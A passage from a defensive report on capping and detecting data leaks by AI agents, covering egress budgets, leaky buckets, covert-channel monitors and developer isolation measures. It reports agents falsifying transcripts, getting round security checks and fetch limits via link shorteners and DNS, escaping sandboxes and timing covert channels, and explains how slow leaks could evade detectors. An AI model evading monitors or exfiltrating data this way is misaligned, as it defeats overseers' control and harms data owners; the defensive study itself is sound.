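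METR also measures the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 27 hours. Leaking 10 GB at 73 MB a day would take 137 days, about 120 times as long.

That comparison doesn't settle whether an agent could leak data for 137 days, because a time horizon measures how much work a task takes, and most of a slow leak is waiting. A skilled person might need only an hour to set up a daily upload that then runs for months. By that measure, a slow leak could be a short task, well within such a model's reach. An agent that set up a program to send the data wouldn't have to be active while it ran.

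A model that can do 27 hours of skilled work may still be unable to keep a leak going for weeks. The operator may end the session, change a password or give the next agent a different job. If a leak has a 1% chance each day of breaking down or being discovered, only about a quarter of such leaks would reach day 137. A time horizon is also measured on tasks that researchers set, so it doesn't show whether a model would pursue a hidden aim from one session to the next.

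### What an agent can learn about a limit

An agent may read about a limit in its instructions or public documentation, or infer one from an error message. The OpenAI agents worked hard to learn the rules of their test. They read the research paper that described it and concluded that a program would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, but at least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments as far as METR could tell.

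An operator should take egress totals from equipment that the agent can't reach, rather than from the agent's own record of its actions.

The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. In the cases METR saw, they mostly did this when a check blocked their next step, and METR describes these efforts as fairly short-sighted. METR isn't confident that its searches would have found subtler attempts.

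If agents learn mainly from being blocked, they will learn more about a quota, which reveals roughly where its limit is when it rejects a request, than about an alarm that only an analyst sees. Copies of an agent can also share what they learn. Some of the OpenAI agents that were near the end of their allotted time ran risky experiments on the scoring system and arranged for the others to get the results.

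An agent that knows its limit and uses nearly all of it leaves a pattern of repeated near-quota use. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes gaps in rate limits among the ways an application can leak data its model has memorised. It is a position paper that proposes what to monitor, so it doesn't establish how well this pattern would work as a warning sign.

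A rough calculation suggests that alerting on five or more days near the threshold in a 30-day period could work on a host with regular traffic. For example, a workstation might average 200 MB a day, with a σ of 40 MB and a threshold of 320 MB. If its daily totals follow a bell curve, about 1.3% of harmless days fall within the top tenth of the allowance, between 288 and 320 MB. Five or more such days would occur by chance in about one 30-day period in 29,000. With 1,000 workstations, that is one false alarm about every 2.4 years.

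False alarms would probably be much more common for agents. An agent may have several busy days in a row because a large job can last all week, and a job that uses as much of its quota as it can will end every day near the limit. The rule would also miss any leak that kept the total well below the limit. Near-quota use is therefore a good reason to check what job the agent was doing, but weak evidence of a leak by itself.

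An operator can apply the same test across a fleet on a single day. If 1,000 agents had the workstation's distribution, about 13 would normally finish a given day in the top tenth of their allowance. If 100 did, the operator should first check whether they were all working on the same large job.

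## What can cap a leak that no alarm will catch?

An egress budget, a fixed cap on how much an entity may send, limits a leak even if the leak looks exactly like harmless traffic. Once the entity has used up its budget, a gateway blocks anything more it tries to send. The drawback is that this blocks harmless traffic too.

### A total that never resets

An operator might let an agent send 50 MB over a two-week project, with at most 10 MB going to destinations outside the company. No more than 10 MB can then leave the company, however the agent spaces its transfers. Per-destination caps alone would not achieve this, because they add up across destinations. Per-agent caps add up across a fleet in the same way, so *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) compares them with a shared ledger, though for agents that spend money.

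*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, derives a tighter limit for each kind of sensitive data. For payroll data, for example, the system keeps a running total of how much an agent has read and another of everything the agent has sent since it began reading that data. The leak can't exceed the smaller total, because processing data can't add information about the original. This limit holds for the running totals, not for each request separately. If an agent reads 10 kB in one request and sends 4 kB in a later one, the smaller amount in each request is zero, but up to 4 kB may have leaked. The proof assumes that the system counts data sent by every route, including DNS lookups.

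The operator also has to decide how large the budget should be. *FactGate* (2026), a design for a gateway that limits how much data an agent may read for a task, requires the budget to be acceptable even if the agent uses all of it. Unlike a baseline, which is set from normal activity, the budget is therefore based on how much data the organisation can tolerate losing. A task that involves 200 customer records with five fields each would need 1,000 units. But the units don't measure harm, and *FactGate* describes its accounting as a compliance measure that doesn't make data resistant to extraction.

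### How a leaky bucket works

A fixed total suits a project with an end date, but an agent that runs indefinitely needs a budget that renews, usually implemented as a leaky bucket. In the version used here, the bucket holds permission to send data. Each transfer removes some, and the bucket refills at a set rate until it is full.

The table shows a bucket with a capacity of 10 MB that gains 2 MB every night.

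| Day | In the bucket | Agent tries to send | Gateway lets through | After the nightly refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 MB | 6 MB | 6 MB | 6 MB |
| 2 | 6 MB | 5 MB | 5 MB | 3 MB |
| 3 | 3 MB | 8 MB | 3 MB | 2 MB |
| 4 | 2 MB | 1 MB | 1 MB | 3 MB |

The capacity limits bursts, but the refill rate determines the long-run total. A program that sends 2 MB every day is never refused, so the refill rate is also a permitted leak rate if the agent sends nothing else. This bucket allows about 70 MB in 30 days and 740 MB in a year. At that pace, 100 MB of source code would take 46 days to leave, and a 10 GB database would take almost 14 years. A monthly quota works the same way, with one large refill a month.

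A bucket uses the same arithmetic as CUSUM. The amount missing from the bucket rises with each day's traffic, falls by the refill rate and never drops below zero. CUSUM raises an alarm when such a total passes its limit, while a bucket refuses traffic. But settings that suit a detector make a poor cap. The CUSUM for the noisy host subtracted 210 MB a day, and a bucket with that refill rate would let a host that stopped its ordinary work leak 210 MB a day indefinitely.

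*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses a bucket to limit an agent's temporary extra permissions instead of its bytes. Permissions use up the budget for as long as the agent holds them, and the agent loses them all when the budget reaches zero. Each request uses more of the budget if the agent has recently made others, including refused ones. In one possible setting, a request straight after three others would use four times the normal amount. If the budget is too low for a request, the agent's owner decides whether to allow it. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, so an agent can't get a bigger budget by starting copies of itself.

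### Metere's capacity ledger

A byte budget counts harmless text and hidden data equally. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a monitor that tries to count only the hidden data. All of an agent's outgoing text passes through one checkpoint, where a series of stages can inspect, rewrite, delay or cancel it.

The monitor's capacity ledger keeps a leaky bucket for each destination, measured in bits of possible hidden information. One stage estimates the maximum number of bits a message could hide. For a random-looking string made from 64 different symbols, for example, the estimate is at most 6 bits per character. Another stage subtracts the estimate from the destination's bucket and delays or cancels further suspicious messages when the bucket is empty.

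Ordinary prose should use little of the budget, so the refill rate can be far lower than for a byte budget. Data can still leak at that rate, though. At 100 bits an hour (300 bytes a day), a 32-byte key would leave in about two and a half hours. Each destination also has its own bucket, so an operator would need another limit on the total across destinations.

Metere tested the monitor with programs that hid random secrets in messages and others that tried to recover them from the output. When every stage enforced its rules, the recovery programs did no better than chance on any of the text methods tested. By default, several stages only write to a log, including the one responsible for enforcing the ledger. In that mode, the monitor destroyed about 60% of the hidden information in text on average, but it flagged every attempt it let through.

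These tests covered short secrets and mostly measured whether rewriting destroyed them. Metere reports no separate result for the ledger, so the tests don't show how much data would leak over several weeks at a given refill rate, or how much harmless traffic the ledger would hold up. Metere says the estimates deliberately err on the high side, which can penalise harmless attachments and random identifiers. But the benchmark doesn't test whether they stay high enough for methods the scanner wasn't built to measure. *L3M* avoids this uncertainty by counting a message's full length in a lossless encoding as potential leakage, including any harmless content.

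### Fewer destinations and separate workloads

An operator can also limit where data may go. In *ChainCaps* (2026), each data source has a list of the places its data may ever reach, and each tool that handles the data can restrict that list further. An agent could then send search terms to the web and payroll data only to the finance system. The list doesn't limit how much data goes to permitted destinations, so an operator would still need a budget.

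A permitted destination can also lead to others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Anthropic judged that these and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. For a large storage service, the list of permitted destinations should specify the account where possible, not just the domain.

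Separating workloads makes both caps and baselines more effective. Suppose one job on the noisy host (σ = 100 MB a day) handles customer records and has a σ of only 10 MB. If the operator moves that job to its own machine, the lowest leak rate that a 30-day baseline can detect there falls from 73 to 7.3 MB a day. The operator can also set a much smaller budget for the job without interfering with the other work. But the new machine must not be able to pass records freely to the noisy one, or a leak could take that route, as the stolen data did at RUAG.

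### Credentials and environments that expire

Replacing a credential can make a partly leaked copy useless. If the operator replaces a 3 kB private key every six hours, a steady leak of 4 kB a day exposes only a third of each key.

This protection disappears if the sender can use the whole day's allowance in one burst. With a leaky bucket, the most that can leave during a key's lifetime is

capacity + refill rate × lifetime

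and that total has to stay well below the size of the key, because part of a key can make the rest easier to work out. A bucket with a capacity of 500 bytes and a refill rate of 4 kB a day allows 1.5 kB in six hours, which is already half the key. Few useful agents could work within such a limit.

In most systems, rotating credentials limits how long a stolen one works but doesn't prevent the theft. A token that expires after an hour gives a thief at most an hour of access, unless the leak continues. Leaking a new 32-byte token every hour takes only 768 bytes a day, but a persistence detector might notice the 24 regular transfers. Rotation doesn't help with documents or customer records, which remain valuable after the credentials that protected them expire.

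Short-lived environments interrupt leaks that depend on a program or a store of collected data staying in place. If the operator destroys the sandbox after each task, a program that was sending data every day disappears with it. But every new sandbox has to install its software again and starts without any saved work.

Like a baseline, the budget must persist after each sandbox ends, because 100 sandboxes a day with 10 MB each could send 1 GB. Shared services also must not carry data from one sandbox to the next, which OpenAI's package server did.

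### Keeping secrets out of reach

An agent can't leak a secret it can't read. Many agents need to use a credential but don't need to see it, so the operator can have a proxy outside the sandbox add the credential to approved requests. The agent gets the result of each request but never handles the credential.

Metere uses a similar arrangement for the keys that sign legitimate images and audio. A separate program creates a new key for each process and keeps the private half. In the strongest version of the design, the process can request signatures but can't read the private key. An attacker who takes control of the process then can't steal the key, but can still request signatures until the process restarts.

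When an agent has to read data, the operator can limit how much it reads. Under the rule in *L3M*, an agent that has read 50 kB of customer records can leak no more than 50 kB of them, even if it sends gigabytes.

### What AI developers do

AI developers have an advantage in protecting model weights because the files are very large. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the computing environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when bandwidth use is unusual, and it expected eventually to set limits so low that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult. Anthropic gave no figure. To make 1 TB of weights take a year to steal, the limit across all outbound routes combined would have to be about 2.7 GB a day, or 250 kilobits per second. Anthropic also said that setting up the controls had forced it to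 find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated on isolation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes stronger sandboxes, fewer standing privileges, and network controls designed so that breaking into one workload or service isn't enough to reach the internet.

These changes didn't close every route. On 20 September, an agent used a misconfigured DNS service in its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours later. Even under a cap of 60 kB a day, an agent could leak about 6 kB in two and a half hours, enough for two private keys.

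OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced an offline environment for training and evaluating these models. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026).

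OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. Some escaped their sandboxes through software bugs, and others communicated between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. A network byte counter would not record this communication. OpenAI fixed flaws and built detectors for covert channels, but it acknowledges that more capable models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about.

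OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its statement of 18 November 2026, says that frontier training has no live internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary surround research workloads in three layers, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

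The offline rule stops applying when employees start using a model for their work, which happens before its public release. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and relies more on the model's alignment, automatic safeguards and monitoring, with particular attention to attempts to send data out.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

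### Do caps block too much legitimate work?

In August, OpenAI reported that strict isolation had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and many workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation infeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

Defenders of caps can reply that a narrow task seldom needs to send much. The agent in the earlier example sends 5 MB on an ordinary editing day, with a σ of 1 MB. A cap of 10 MB would be five standard deviations above that and would rarely interrupt its work. When the agent has to publish a 500 MB dataset, it can ask for a one-off exception for that destination. Download limits can stay generous because only the requests count against an egress budget. An operator can sometimes eliminate even those requests, as OpenAI's stored web shows.

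The reply is much weaker for agents whose job is to communicate, such as those that answer customers' emails or search the live web. An agent that sends its working text to an outside model also needs a large data budget for that connection, unless the operator runs the model in-house.

Reviewing exceptions also takes people's time. If each of 1,000 agents reached its cap once a month, someone would have to judge about 33 requests a day. If reviewers approved them without checking, the cap would no longer limit how much data could leak.

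### Which payloads stay exposed

The table shows how much of each payload could leave under three fixed budgets that never refill.

| Payload | 10 kB budget | 10 MB budget | 1 GB budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key, 3 kB | All | All | All |
| Text, 1 MB | 1% | All | All |
| Source code, 100 MB | 0.01% | 10% | All |
| Database, 10 GB | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Model weights, 1 TB | Almost none | 0.001% | 0.1% |

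A budget of 10 MB protects the weights and most of the database, though the 0.1% that could still leak holds the records of 100,000 people. It doesn't protect passwords, keys or most individual documents. A budget of 10 kB would protect most of the text, but an agent could use it up with a few dozen web requests.

The operator can keep keys and passwords outside the sandbox or make them expire quickly. Neither works for a confidential document that the agent has to read, so the operator has to choose which documents to give the agent and where it may send anything afterwards.
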